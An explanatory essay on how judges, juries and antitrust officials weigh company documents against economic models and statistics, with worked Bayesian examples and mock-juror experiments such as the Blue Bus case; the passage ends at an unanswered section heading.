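# How regulators and courts weigh simple documentary evidence against complex statistical evaluations

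## Documents, models and the people who must weigh them

Courts and regulators decide many disputes using both written records and statistical analysis. Documentary evidence means emails, memos, plans and reports, usually written before the dispute began. Model-based evidence means results from a statistical or simulation model, which an expert builds and then explains to people who mostly could not have built it themselves. Many lawyers and economists believe that decision-makers without statistical training give readable documents more weight than complex statistical evidence of equal or greater worth, a supposed tendency known here as the asymmetry. Much of the argument about it comes from American merger control, where an email and an economic model often bear on the same question.

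In a hypothetical merger case, three companies sell a product at $10, with 40%, 30% and 30% of sales, and the two smaller ones want to combine. The government objects and offers as evidence a year-old email in which the buyer's chief executive told the board that owning the rival would let the company raise prices. It also offers an economist's report with a simulation that predicts a price rise of 5%. Anyone can read the email in ten seconds, but judging the simulation requires knowing how economists estimate demand. The companies' economist has probably also filed a competing report that predicts no rise.

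Antitrust lawyers use the term "hot document" for a company's own document, such as an email, that predicts or admits the harm at issue. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Analytical, Economic, and Evidentiary Tools*, a chapter of the 2023 Merger Guidelines, explains how the two federal merger agencies weigh company documents and economic models. The agencies trust records from the normal course of business more than anything a company wrote once it expected a review. They treat plans to raise prices as potentially "highly informative", but give little weight to the absence of such plans. They also consider economic modelling, and trust it more when the data are good and the methods rigorous, but the chapter does not rank hot documents above models.

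In *Proving Anticompetitive Impact*, Harkrider (2005), a practising merger lawyer, would give great weight to both a company email and a merger simulation if the email came from senior management and the simulation rested on measured customer behaviour. Salespeople and junior managers, Harkrider cautioned, often write with bravado. Harkrider also objected to the agencies' one-sided treatment of company files, arguing that a firm about to spend $100 million on a competitor has surely thought about prices, so if its files don't mention them, that should carry some weight.

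### Who decides, and how sure they must be

In court, a jury decides the disputed facts in many claims for damages, and a judge decides them in trials without a jury, such as government suits to stop a merger. Most merger disputes never reach trial. Harkrider reported that more than half of significant merger investigations ended in enforcement action, usually a negotiated settlement. Companies will often sell part of a business to save a deal, even when the government would probably lose at trial, so an official's reading of the evidence frequently decides the outcome. Unlike jurors, officials can ask staff economists to check a model.

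The Federal Trade Commission can also try cases in-house. Mondaq's *Merger Enforcement Under Trump 2.0* says the agency traditionally got a temporary order from a federal court and then argued the merits in-house. Law360's *FTC's Ferguson* reports a shift to challenging mergers exclusively in federal court, which puts more of these decisions before generalist judges.

The usual standard of proof in civil cases is the preponderance of the evidence, or "more likely than not", which judges commonly understand as a probability above 50%. But the merger statute forbids mergers whose effect "may be" to lessen competition substantially, and courts have read those words as requiring a reasonable likelihood of harm, not certainty. The economist's 5% is the size of the predicted price rise, not its probability, so a judge could be 90% sure of a 5% rise or only 20% sure of it.

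Harkrider pointed out that a claim can meet the standard at each step and still be improbable overall. Suppose the government must show that it has defined the market correctly, that new competitors are unlikely to enter, and that the merger would harm competition if both are true. A judge who is barely over 50% confident of each point might find for the government on all three. If the points are independent, though, the probability that all three are true is about 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. In practice they are rarely independent, since a narrow market definition also makes entry look harder.

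### How the index, the regression and the simulation work

The simplest number in a merger case is a market share. The next simplest is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares of all firms in a market. As the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* explains, it runs from near zero, when there are many small firms of similar size, to 10,000 for a monopoly. For the three companies above:

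- Before the merger: 40² + 30² + 30² = 1,600 + 900 + 900 = 3,400.
- After the merger: 40² + 60² = 1,600 + 3,600 = 5,200.

The rise is 1,800 points. It can also be calculated as 2*ab*, where *a* and *b* are the merging firms' market shares, here 2 × 30 × 30. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, the agencies presume a merger unlawful if it raises the index by more than 100 points and either leaves the index above 1,800 or creates a firm with over 30% of the market. The companies can rebut the presumption. The Global Legal Post reports that the second Trump administration kept these Biden-era guidelines.

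The arithmetic is easy, but the shares depend on where someone draws the boundary of the market. Suppose customers would readily switch to a substitute that the government left out, and that many tiny firms together sell as much of it as the three companies together sell of their own product. Including the substitute halves all three companies' shares. After the merger, the index is about 1,300 and the merged firm has exactly 30%, so the presumption no longer applies.

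Multiple regression estimates how an outcome varies with several other things at once. The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Multiple Regression and Advanced Statistical Models* (2025), a chapter of a manual for judges, gives the example of a cartel, where an expert wants to know how much the conspiracy added to prices after allowing for costs. In its plainest form the expert writes

price = *a* + *b* × cost + *c* × cartel + error,

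where "cartel" is 1 in months when the conspiracy was running and 0 in other months. A computer picks the values of *a*, *b* and *c* that make the squared errors as small as possible in total. If *c* comes out at 2, prices were $2 higher in cartel months than costs alone would lead one to expect. The defendant's expert will look for a missing variable. If demand also happened to surge in those months, *c* has absorbed the surge, and the $2 overstates what the cartel did.

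In a merger case, a regression can compare prices in cities where both companies compete with prices in cities where only one operates. Harkrider thought such comparisons were often the best evidence available, because they rely on little more than the assumption that the future will resemble the past.

A merger simulation requires more assumptions. *Enhancing the Merger Simulation Toolkit with ML/AI* (Chiang, Collison and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard method in three steps. First, the economist estimates how customers respond to prices, including which rival they switch to when one product gets more expensive. Second, the economist assumes how firms compete, typically that each sets its most profitable price given the others' prices. This assumption implies a markup for each product, which the economist subtracts from the observed price to get the firm's cost. Third, the economist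 puts the merging products under one owner and solves for the new prices.

With made-up inputs, the invented merger works like this. The demand estimates imply a markup of $4 on the $10 price, and therefore a cost of $6. They also show that when either merging company raises its price, one in five of the customers it loses goes to the other. Before the merger, each lost customer costs the company $4. Afterwards, one in five of them still buys from the same owner, so a higher price loses less money than it used to. If demand follows a straight line and the third company leaves its price alone, the formula for two equal firms is

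price rise = markup × *d* ÷ 2(1 − *d*),

where *d* is the fraction of lost customers who go to the merger partner. That gives 4 × 0.2 ÷ 1.6, or $0.50, which is the 5% in the economist's report.

If the economist had not measured where customers go, and had instead assumed that they divide between the remaining companies by market share, *d* would be 30/70 and the predicted rise would be $1.50, or 15%. Harkrider would not count such a simulation as independent evidence, because it repeats the market shares in another form. If the economist keeps *d* at one in five but replaces the straight line with a curve along which customers' percentage response to a price change stays constant, the new price is $12, a rise of 20%. The 5% and 20% versions use the same current prices, costs and switching. A fact-finder who sees only the headline figure cannot tell how much of it came from the choice of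 curve.

### Two contrasts

Discussions of the asymmetry tend to conflate two contrasts, documents versus statistics and simple versus complex evidence. The email and the simulation differ in both ways, so a judge who prefers the email might be reacting to either difference.

The HHI helps separate the effect of complexity from the effect of being statistical, because it is a simple statistic. Peruzzi (2024), in *The Transfer of Economic Models into the Courtroom*, distinguishes index-based evidence, which consists of simple calculated figures such as market shares and the HHI, from model-based evidence. Economists consider an index alone the less reliable guide to competition, since a firm may have grown large by serving customers better. Yet Peruzzi describes judges who declined to choose between the two sides' models and relied on the index instead, an outcome Peruzzi calls neutralisation.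 Such a case shows a simple statistic replacing complex ones, but it doesn't show that judges prefer documents to statistics. An experiment in which jurors distrust a bare percentage has the opposite limitation, because a percentage is so simple that the result reveals little about how people handle complexity.

Documents can also be hard to interpret, and a reader who understands every word can still get the economics wrong. Manne and Williamson (2005), in *Hot Docs vs. Cold Economics*, gave the example of a business plan that refers to the company's "market". Managers use the word for their own purposes, and may mean something very different from the market an economist would define for a merger case. Accounting records raise a similar problem because companies design them for internal control rather than economic measurement.

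### Three claims to test

The asymmetry contains three separate claims, and evidence for one of them may leave the others open.

People close to American antitrust disagree about whether documents get more weight than models. Kanter (2022), in *Antitrust Enforcement*, a speech given as head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that courts reject both sides' models "more often than not". *Spicy Documents Serve up a Paltry Antitrust Meal* (2014), a post on the blog Truth on the Market, said that cases typically rest on economic analysis, with executives' quotes as a supplement. Kanter was arguing for enforcement that relied less on calculated effects, and he offered no count of cases. Even if his remark is accurate, it doesn't show that documents get more weight, because a court that rejects both models may rely on market shares or witnesses instead.

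Manne and Williamson argued that hot documents persuade people far more than their economic significance warrants. Testing that argument requires a measure of what a document is worth as evidence, such as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the document is if the allegation is true than if it is false. It also requires knowing how good the models are. Chiang and colleagues call the predictive record of merger simulation mixed. For the 2013 merger of American Airlines and US Airways, the standard method predicted a median fare increase of 1.45%, while a later comparison using actual fares put the increase at 2.92%. The prediction had the right direction but was about half the later estimate, so a judge who discounts such a forecast somewhat is not obviously making a mistake. However, an earlier edition of the *Reference Guide on Multiple Regression*, a guide for judges,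 warned that the only alternative to uncertain statistics might be less reliable anecdote.

Models may have limited influence because judges and juries lack expertise, or because the models themselves are unreliable. Peruzzi reports that many critics blame lack of expertise, and Manne and Williamson quote the antitrust commentator Thomas Piraino's view that most judges, and nearly all juries, lack the training to make economic determinations. Kanter thought that judges who reject both sides' models "are on to something", because nobody can reliably make the measurements involved. Peruzzi raises the possibility that when two opposed models cancel out, the adversarial system is working as designed, having exposed both as too fragile to decide the case. If lack of expertise is the cause, training should change how much weight people give to models, and agency economists should rely on hot documents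 less than jurors do. If the models are fragile, trained readers may be more sceptical of them than untrained readers are.

### Safety cases and AI evaluations

Officials who oversee artificial intelligence face a related problem when a developer submits a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They may also have company plans and internal memos to read. Part of the evidence in a safety case comes from evaluations, which are tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do. The results are usually reported as a rate, such as a forbidden action in 3 of 1,000 trials. This rate is as easy to read as a market share, but its implications for the system in use depend on how the testers chose the tasks and whether the model behaves the same way outside the test.

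## What weight a document and a model deserve in theory

To judge whether fact-finders overrate documents, one needs some idea of how much weight documents and models deserve. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after seeing new evidence, offers a way to calculate it. Its simplest version uses odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

Odds of 4 to 1 mean a probability of 4 in 5, or 80%. The formula is the same whether the evidence is an email or a statistic, and however easy it is to read. Difficulty matters only indirectly, because a judge who can't follow a simulation is less sure what its ratio is.

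### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a judge starts at even odds that a merger will harm customers, and that emails like the chief executive's turn up in 40% of harmful mergers and 10% of harmless ones. The email then has a likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.1, or 4. The odds of harm become 4 to 1, so the judge should be 80% sure of harm.

The judge now starts again from even odds and considers only the economist's model. A sound model of this kind predicts harm in 90% of harmful mergers and in 10% of harmless ones. Its ratio is 0.9/0.1, or 9, which raises the judge's probability of harm to 90%. On these numbers, the model deserves more weight than the email.

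But the judge can't check the model, and thinks there is a 50% chance that the economist shaped it to please the client and would have reported harm regardless. The chance of seeing a report of harm is then:

- If the merger is harmful: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.95.
- If the merger is harmless: 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.55.

The ratio falls to 0.95/0.55, or about 1.7, and the probability of harm falls to 63%. A judge who gives the email more weight than this model is making no statistical error. The two deserve equal weight when the chance of shaping is one in seven, so a much milder suspicion would also justify favoring the email.

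A more accurate model would do little to remove the discount. Even if a sound model were never wrong, a 50% chance of shaping would limit the ratio to 1/0.5, or 2, and the probability to 67%. The economist would do better to give the judge a reason to trust the analysis, for example by letting a neutral expert rerun it. The discount also doesn't apply to a result that hurts the client. An economist who had shaped the model for the government would never report that the merger was harmless, so such a report must come from a sound model and deserves its full weight.

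The same reasoning applies to the email. If half of all chief executives boast to their boards about prices regardless of the deal, the email's ratio drops to 0.7/0.55, or about 1.3, lower than the suspect model's.

A discounted model still adds some evidence. If it is independent of the email, the judge can multiply their likelihood ratios, and the probability of harm rises from 80% with the email alone to 87% with both. If the economist chose the model's assumptions after reading the email, the two overlap and the model adds less.

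### Honest mistakes and interested experts

An honest expert can also be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when an expert calculates the probability of an event, the figure holds only if the expert's argument is sound. Writing *X* for the event and *A* for "the argument is sound", the probability a reader should use is

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

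In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument has a flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

Ord and colleagues stress that this correction matters mainly for extreme probabilities. A similar chance of error might change a starting figure of 10% only to 10.001%. Most merger predictions are also moderate, so only a large chance of error is a reason to set a model aside.

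To estimate the probability that an argument is sound, Ord and colleagues ask separately whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model applies it adequately to the problem, and whether the calculations are correct. If a judge puts these probabilities at 95%, 80% and 95%, the whole argument has about a 72% chance of being sound. If the judge would return to even odds on learning of a flaw, an expert's estimate of 90% becomes about 79%.

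The calculations are not always the most reliable part. Ord and colleagues cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in roughly 11% of statistical results, mostly from rounding and transcription. For a merger simulation, though, the middle question is probably the most troublesome. In the earlier example, a different demand curve raised the predicted price increase from 5% to 20% with no arithmetic error.

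A judge who can't answer these questions directly can still look at who did the work. In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, Johnson (2017) considers how a court should handle a claim that the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole that destroys the Earth. Nearly everyone qualified to calculate the risk had some connection with the project. All five members of the group CERN set up to assess the collider's safety were physicists from CERN's own theory division.

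Johnson also traces how the reasons given for the collider's safety changed while the conclusion stayed the same, which a judge can notice without knowing any physics. In 1999, physicists gave an assurance that no collider in the foreseeable future could produce a black hole. Two teams showed in 2001 that, under certain assumptions, this collider could. A CERN group answered in 2003 that any such black hole would quickly evaporate, but a pioneer of the evaporation theory questioned it the following year, and in 2008 the defence moved to evidence from astronomy.

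This history makes it more likely that the experts would have declared the collider safe whatever they found, but as Johnson acknowledges, it doesn't make the collider dangerous. John Ellis, a CERN physicist who worked on one of the safety reports, said the reviews were a "foregone conclusion" because an older argument from cosmic rays had always answered each new worry. The phrase sounds like an admission of bias, but if that argument is good, the reports added little evidence because the question was already closed.

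### When two models conflict

In court, each side usually hires its own expert. Peruzzi uses the same probability theory to define when economic models influence a judge. Let *H* be the claim that a merger breaks the law, *e* all the evidence in the case, and *e′* the same evidence with the models taken out. Then:

- Models influence the decision if p(*H* | *e*) ≠ p(*H* | *e′*).
- They strengthen the claim if p(*H* | *e*) > p(*H* | *e′*), and weaken it if p(*H* | *e*) < p(*H* | *e′*).
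- They are irrelevant if p(*H* | *e*) = p(*H* | *e′*).

Peruzzi concludes from these definitions that models strengthened the government's case against a merger of two book publishers, weakened its case against AT&T's purchase of Time Warner, and were irrelevant in a case about a coal joint venture. The definitions concern the judge's beliefs, which nobody can observe. A written opinion gives the judge's stated reasons, but a judge may well be swayed by a model and leave it out of the opinion to make an appeal harder.

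Irrelevance leads to neutralisation, where the judge declines to choose between the two sides' models and decides the case on the concentration index. Peruzzi (2025), in *The Application of Economic Models into the Courtroom*, attributes this partly to the large "attack surface" of economic models. An opponent can dispute a model's many assumptions, while simpler evidence is harder to challenge even when it is less reliable.

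Peruzzi argues that using models can therefore lead to worse decisions. That is hard to reconcile with the definition of irrelevance, under which the judge ends up as confident as if no economist had built a model. The decision can be worse than one by a judge who used the models well, but not worse than one by a judge who never saw them, unless the models also did harm indirectly, for example by taking up time that the companies' lawyers would otherwise have used to attack the index.

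When two experts' models cancel each other out, that does not by itself make a high concentration index stronger evidence. If the index has a likelihood ratio of 2, it raises a probability from 50% to 67% whether or not the models cancel out. Its extra force comes from the legal presumption against mergers that raise concentration past a threshold. When the models cancel out, the companies lose one way to rebut that presumption, and the government may win on market shares that would not have persuaded an economist.

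Manne (2009), in a comment to the Federal Trade Commission, attacked that presumption and suggested removing the index thresholds from the agencies' guidelines. But Manne, a firm believer in economic analysis, also thought economists could identify a merger's effects with enough confidence in only a very small number of cases. If so, judges who set the index aside would often have no good model to replace it.

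A judge is right to ignore two conflicting models when they are equally credible and equally strong. Likelihood ratios of 9 and 1/9 multiply to 1, which leaves the odds unchanged. The judge is also right to ignore them if both results would have been the same whatever the truth. A single model can be uninformative too, if its result shows little beyond its author's choices. CRA's *The evolving role of economic evidence in litigation* (2025), a consultancy's conference report, describes a claimant's regression in a UK case that gave vastly different results after reasonable adjustments, with no way to tell which version was accurate.

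In other cases, ignoring both models throws information away. Suppose the government's model is sound, with a likelihood ratio of 9 towards harm, and the companies' model, which has a 50% chance of having been shaped, has a ratio of 1.7 the other way. Together they give a ratio of about 5.2 towards harm, which would take a judge from even odds to an 84% probability of harm, while a judge who ignores both because the experts disagree would stay at 50%.

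Conflicting models may also support the same conclusion. If one expert predicts a price rise of 8% and the other a rise of 2%, both predict a rise, and the lower figure is especially convincing if it comes from the companies' own expert. Or the models may conflict only because they use different values for one input, such as where customers go when they leave, and the companies' sales records could show which value is right.

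Often only one side presents a model. *Just Like Rube Goldberg* (Peruzzi, 2023) examines fifteen American antitrust cases in which courts admitted the plaintiff's economic model and discussed it in detail. In most of them, the defendant's expert criticised that model without offering an alternative. Good criticism can bring a model's likelihood ratio down towards 1, but it gives no positive reason to think that a merger is harmless, so a judge who treats it as an opposing prediction gives it too much weight.

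### How judges affect the models they receive

Peruzzi suggests that judges might average conflicting models or rely on results that hold across them. Averaging can be manipulated when the experts work for the parties. If a judge takes the midpoint of two estimates, an expert who shifts their own estimate by two percentage points shifts the outcome by one.

*Adversarial Decision-Making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016) analyses this problem as a game. A plaintiff and a defendant see the same evidence, and each proposes a model of what it means, with an amount of damages attached. The court prefers whichever model makes the evidence more likely. If the court can rank the two models perfectly, neither side gains by exaggerating, because the other can win with a slightly more plausible model. Both sides therefore propose the same model, the one that makes the evidence most likely, and the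 court gets the right answer from two self-interested parties even if it has no expertise in building models.

A real court makes mistakes. Froeb and colleagues write the plaintiff's chance of winning as

*L*ₚ^λ ÷ (*L*ₚ^λ + *L*_d^λ),

where *L*ₚ and *L*_d are the likelihoods of the two sides' models, and λ measures how well the court can tell them apart. If the plaintiff's model is twice as likely as the defendant's, the plaintiff wins 50% of the time when λ is 0, 67% when it is 1 and 89% when it is 3. Since a less plausible model now wins sometimes, each side moves away from the most likely interpretation in the direction that suits it. When one side can do this more cheaply than the other, the court's decisions lean on average towards the more extreme party.

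Froeb and colleagues get the same results if the court averages the models, weighting each by how credible the court finds it, so averaging would not remove the exaggeration. The bias shrinks when the court is better at comparing models or has more evidence. Experts would have less reason to shape their models in front of a more capable court, so judges' suspicion that they do is partly a result of judges' own limits.

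Ignoring both models whenever they conflict creates a different incentive, because a company facing a sound model could get it ignored just by commissioning a contrary one. This might not save the merger if the presumption already favours the government, but it could decide the case if market shares are low and the government depends on its model.

### What company documents can establish

The worked example used an assumed likelihood ratio of 4 for the email. Manne and Williamson argue that the real figure for many business documents is much lower, and that courts should exclude much of this material. They discuss documents that contain accounting figures, describe markets, or express intentions.

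Accounting figures that look like plain facts depend on choices the reader doesn't see. Suppose a company makes two products in one factory, which costs $8 million a year to run. Each product brings in $8 million a year and has $2 million in separate costs. If the accountant splits the factory's cost evenly, each product earns $2 million. If the accountant splits it by floor space, and the first product takes up seven-eighths of the building, the first loses $1 million and the second earns $5 million, which might look like a monopoly profit. Manne and Williamson quote the accounting scholar George Benston, who claimed to be "capable of proving anything I want with cost accounting data". A profit figure in a memo therefore depends on assumptions, as a model's output does, but nobody cross-examines the assumptions behind the memo.

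Descriptions of markets have the vocabulary problem already mentioned, and they often follow a company's internal divisions. A county sales manager may write about "the county market" even if customers willingly drive to the next county.

Statements of intent are the classic hot documents. Manne and Williamson point out that managers in competitive industries also want to crush their rivals, and that these managers also write that they will do whatever it takes. If such language is as common in harmless mergers as in harmful ones, its likelihood ratio is 1, however bad it sounds. The language may also refer to something other than the issue in the case. In one merger case, the government produced a memo in which an executive hoped to "manipulate the market more effectively", but the judge found that the memo was mainly about markets such as the Soviet Union and China, not the American market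 at issue.

According to the post on Truth on the Market, a company that wants to raise prices and believes it can may still be unable to, because customers may leave. Manne and Williamson add that a company sees only its own data and whatever is public, while the agencies can demand price and cost data from every firm in the industry. They conclude that the later economic analysis already includes anything useful in the company's own forecast.

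Other antitrust scholars disagree, and Manne and Williamson quote several of them. Marina Lao argues that nobody is likely to know the probable effects of a practice better than the firm engaging in it. Spencer Waller observes that large companies spend so much on strategic planning that they must take the results seriously. Thomas Piraino thinks courts should concentrate on motives because judges assess motives every day and have little expertise in economics.

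Piraino's argument is the weakest of these here. Judges may be excellent at working out what an executive wanted and still learn little about what will happen to prices. Lao and Waller make a better case because they give a reason to expect a company's forecasts to be right more often than chance. Neither Lao and Waller nor Manne and Williamson offer a measured success rate.

The strongest reason to value old documents is that they were written before the case. In the worked example, the model lost most of its value because the economist might have shaped it for the case. Someone who wrote an email a year earlier usually had no case in mind, which is why the Justice Department's guidelines give more weight to records from the normal course of business. Economic analysis makes such documents redundant only if the fact-finder can trust the analysis. Otherwise, an email with modest value may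 be the best evidence available.

But people also tailor documents for other readers. Manne and Williamson mention managers who want credit for a success or support for a project, and investment bankers who exaggerate a deal's benefits because they earn their fee only if it closes. A banker's forecast that a merger will let the company raise prices may be no more honest than an expert report.

Manne and Williamson do not object to documents that record what happened. If a company's files show that it had to cut its price when a new product appeared, that is good evidence that the two products compete. A sales log of where lost customers went would deserve more weight than the chief executive's email, and could also supply the measurement on which the simulation's 5% depends.

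### Careful companies and missing emails

Lawyers can teach staff what not to write. Manne and Williamson quote Richard Posner, a judge and antitrust scholar, who wrote that whether evidence of bad intent exists often depends on luck and the defendant's legal sophistication. They fear that relying on hot documents punishes innocent firms that had no reason to watch their language and lets careful guilty firms escape.

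Manne calls evidence of intent a "one-way ratchet" because finding it can condemn a company, but not finding it does not clear the company. Under Bayes' rule, the ratchet cannot be strictly one-way. If finding an email makes harm more probable, then searching properly and not finding one must make harm less probable, though the two effects can differ greatly in size.

In the worked example, damaging emails turned up in 40% of harmful mergers and 10% of harmless ones. Their absence therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.9, which lowers the probability of harm from 50% to 40%. If legal training cut both rates by a factor of ten, to 4% and 1%, finding such an email would still have a ratio of 4. But finding none would have a ratio of 0.96/0.99, which lowers the probability only from 50% to about 49%.

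The agencies usually give little weight to missing plans, which is therefore reasonable when a company's lawyers have warned everyone about email. But if managers write whatever they think, Harkrider's complaint about one-sided treatment is justified, and the absence of any discussion of prices should count in the company's favour.

### One email among millions

Lawyers found the email by searching the company's files for the worst thing in them, but the calculations so far treat it as though the judge had come across it by chance. Manne and Williamson cite a 2005 case in which the video-rental chain Blockbuster answered a government request with the equivalent of 1,900 boxes of documents, after nearly 16,000 hours of work by outside lawyers. At 2,500 pages a box, that would be almost five million pages.

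Suppose a company planning a merger has a million files. Each file has a 1 in 200,000 chance of containing an alarming remark about prices if the merger is harmless, and a 1 in 50,000 chance if it is harmful. An alarming remark in a file picked at random therefore has a likelihood ratio of 4. But a search of all the files would find about 5 such remarks in the harmless case and 20 in the harmful one. The probability of finding at least one is 99.3% in the harmless case and almost exactly 100% in the harmful one, so finding one in a full search has a likelihood ratio of about 1.01 and is almost no evidence that the merger is harmful.

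If the company had only 10,000 files, the chance of finding at least one alarming remark would be 4.9% in the harmless case and 18.1% in the harmful one. The same email would have a likelihood ratio of about 3.7 and raise the probability of the harmful case from 50% to 79%. A fact-finder who doesn't know how many files the lawyers searched cannot tell these two situations apart by reading the email.

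The total number of alarming remarks is much more informative than the worst one. With a million files and independent remarks, finding about 11 would leave the odds unchanged, and finding only 5 would be strong evidence that the merger was harmless. Real emails come in chains and copy one another, so a count is weaker evidence than this calculation implies. The author's position also matters. If the only memo the board read before approving the deal predicts higher prices, there was no large pile to choose from, so the discount for searching mostly disappears.

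Lawyers can also quote selectively from a document. They might quote an executive's email about raising prices but leave out the next sentence, which explains why the increase would never work. Truth on the Market accused the Federal Trade Commission of selective quotation in a case against an Idaho hospital system, where the commission quoted executives on prices although the trial court had found that the merger was meant primarily to improve patient outcomes.

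Economists can select results in much the same way. An economist might try 20 versions of a regression, each with a 10% chance of wrongly showing harm, and report one that shows harm. If the errors are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one version will show harm for a harmless merger. The reported result then has a likelihood ratio of at most about 1.1, even if every calculation in it is correct. Versions that use the same data tend to make the same errors, so the problem is usually less severe.

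Froeb and Kobayashi (1996), in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, offer a more hopeful result about selected statistics. In their idealised model of a civil trial, the jury starts out biased and wrongly treats the evidence it sees as a random sample. It still reaches the decision it would have reached with full information, as long as both sides choose to produce evidence. How far this helps in practice depends on what each side can produce. A company accused on the basis of one email can show the judge the rest of its files. The opponent of a regression can rerun it with different assumptions, but may never learn how many versions the economist tried first.

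## Experiments with mock jurors

Bayes' rule gives the weight that evidence deserves. To find out what weight people actually give it, psychologists ask students or members of the public for verdicts in short invented trials. The best-known experiments compare a bare percentage with a witness who is right the same percentage of the time. People rate the two as about equally convincing but still decide the cases differently.

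### The Blue Bus case

Naked statistical evidence is a statistic about a group that a party offers as proof about one member, without evidence specific to that member. The usual example is based on *Smith v. Rapid Transit*, which the highest court of Massachusetts decided in 1945. *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (Thomson, 1986) summarises the case. The plaintiff showed that a carelessly driven bus on Main Street had injured her, and that the defendant held the only franchise for a bus line on that street. The court thought that the "mathematical chances" perhaps favoured her somewhat, but ruled for the company. In the version scholars later developed, nobody can identify the bus, but the Blue Bus Company runs 80% of the buses in town. A civil claim needs only a probability above 50%, yet most scholars who discuss the case would not make the company pay.

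The psychologist Gary Wells turned the puzzle into an experiment in *Naked Statistical Evidence of Liability* (1992). A colour-blind woman called Mrs Prob sees a bus kill her dog and sues the Blue Bus Company. Only one other firm, the Grey Bus Company, uses the road. Wells gave different participants different evidence:

- **Traffic share:** Blue buses make up 80% of the bus traffic on the road.
- **Weigh attendant:** An attendant at a weigh station recorded a blue bus at a time that fits the accident. The attendant's records are right 80% of the time.
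- **Tyre tracks:** An official compares the tracks with the buses. They match 80% of Blue's buses and 20% of Grey's.
- **Tyre tracks with a belief:** An official uses a matching technique that is right 80% of the time, and believes that a particular blue bus killed the dog.

In every version, participants put the probability that a blue bus was responsible at about 80%. But only 8.2% of those who read the traffic figures found the company liable, compared with 67.1% of those who read the attendant's evidence. Participants also rarely found against the company on the tyre tracks alone, but often did so on the official's belief.

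The difference between 8.2% and 67.1% probably doesn't reflect a preference for documents over statistics, even though the attendant's logbook is a document written before the dispute began. Verdicts also differed between the two tyre-track versions, which contain no documents and both rest on an expert's comparison of tyres. The log entry and the official's belief both identify the bus as blue and might be mistaken, while the traffic share and the bare match only describe how buses are distributed between the two companies.

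*The Effects of Low versus High Cognitive Load on Judgments of Probability* (Tripp, 2010), an undergraduate thesis, found a smaller effect. The experiment compared the weigh attendant with the tyre tracks, and lowered the figure from 80% to 40% in half the cases. Across both figures, 44% of participants who read the attendant's evidence found the company liable, against 24% of those who read about the tracks. Yet in the 80% cases, participants who read about the tracks gave a slightly higher average estimate that a blue bus was responsible, 77% against 69% for the attendant.

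Tripp also tested whether participants knew the standard of proof. The instructions defined "preponderance of the evidence" as more than 50%, but 38 of the 152 students got its meaning wrong in a multiple-choice question immediately afterwards. Such confusion might make people too reluctant to find anyone liable, but it doesn't explain the Wells effect, since a juror who demands 90% certainty should reject both kinds of 80% evidence. The effect remained among the 92 participants in the final analysis, which excluded these students.

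### Explanations that failed and explanations that survived

Wells proposed that jurors reason backwards from the fact to the evidence. If a grey bus killed the dog, the attendant's entry was probably wrong, but the traffic figures would be just as accurate whichever company was to blame. On this theory, people use evidence in a verdict only if learning the truth about the accident could change what they believe about that evidence.

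Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé (1999), in *Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence*, named the Wells effect and ran three experiments to explain it. According to Tripp's account, they first tested whether people prefer to adopt another person's belief. When a computer program instead of a human witness concluded that the Blue Bus Company was responsible, participants accepted the conclusion just as readily. The researchers also tested whether jurors want somebody to commit to a yes or no, but verdicts did not depend significantly on whether the witness stated a conclusion.

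The explanation with the most consistent support was ease of simulation, the idea that people hesitate to find against a defendant whose innocence they can easily imagine. In one version, the official still believed that a blue bus was responsible, but admitted under cross-examination that a grey bus could have done it. Participants gave the same probability as before, yet fewer found the company liable. Wells's theory does not easily explain this result, because the official's belief would still be false if a grey bus had killed the dog. However, when the experimenters asked participants how easily they could imagine a grey bus causing the accident, the answers accounted for only part of the difference in verdicts.

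In another 1999 study, Sykes and Johnson tested whether verdicts depend on how surprised people would be to learn that the less likely company was responsible. Tripp reports that surprise helped explain verdicts when a witness said a blue bus had killed the dog, but not when participants had only the statistics.

Arkes, Shoots-Reinhard and Mayes (2012), in *Disjunction Between Probability and Verdict in Juror Decision Making*, ran five more experiments. They replicated the Wells effect, then looked for other evidence that changes verdicts without changing the stated probability. In one experiment, adding a witness whose testimony was worthless changed participants' verdicts but not their estimates of whether the Blue Bus Company was responsible. This suggests that a company email with a likelihood ratio of 1 might sway a verdict even if jurors said it had not changed their view of the facts.

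People in these experiments responded to probability. When Arkes and colleagues changed how strongly the evidence pointed to one company, participants' probability estimates changed, and their verdicts changed accordingly. Participants also handled some probabilities badly. If only two companies could be responsible, evidence against Blue and equally strong evidence clearing Grey should have the same effect, but the two kinds of evidence produced different estimates and verdicts.

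The same researchers asked participants whether it is unfair to blame a company without proof that it was directly involved. Agreement correlated strongly with verdicts in favor of the Blue Bus Company. This doesn't prove that a sense of fairness caused the verdicts, because people might have chosen a verdict first and justified it afterwards. But it fits the finding that probability is only one of several influences on verdicts.

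Tripp tested whether the extra influences require deliberate thought. While they considered the case, some participants had to remember a sequence of seven colours and others a sequence of two. If verdicts depend on deliberate thought and probability estimates don't, distraction should make the verdicts follow the probabilities more closely. Among the distracted participants in the 80% cases, 73% found the company liable on the attendant's evidence and 46% on the tracks. This difference was not statistically significant, but the groups were too small to show that the Wells effect had disappeared.

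Tripp points out that participants can take the 80% figure straight from the case summary when estimating the probability. Some may have repeated it without believing that it described this particular accident. If so, the gap between their beliefs and their decisions would be smaller than it looks.

### Is the reluctance a mistake?

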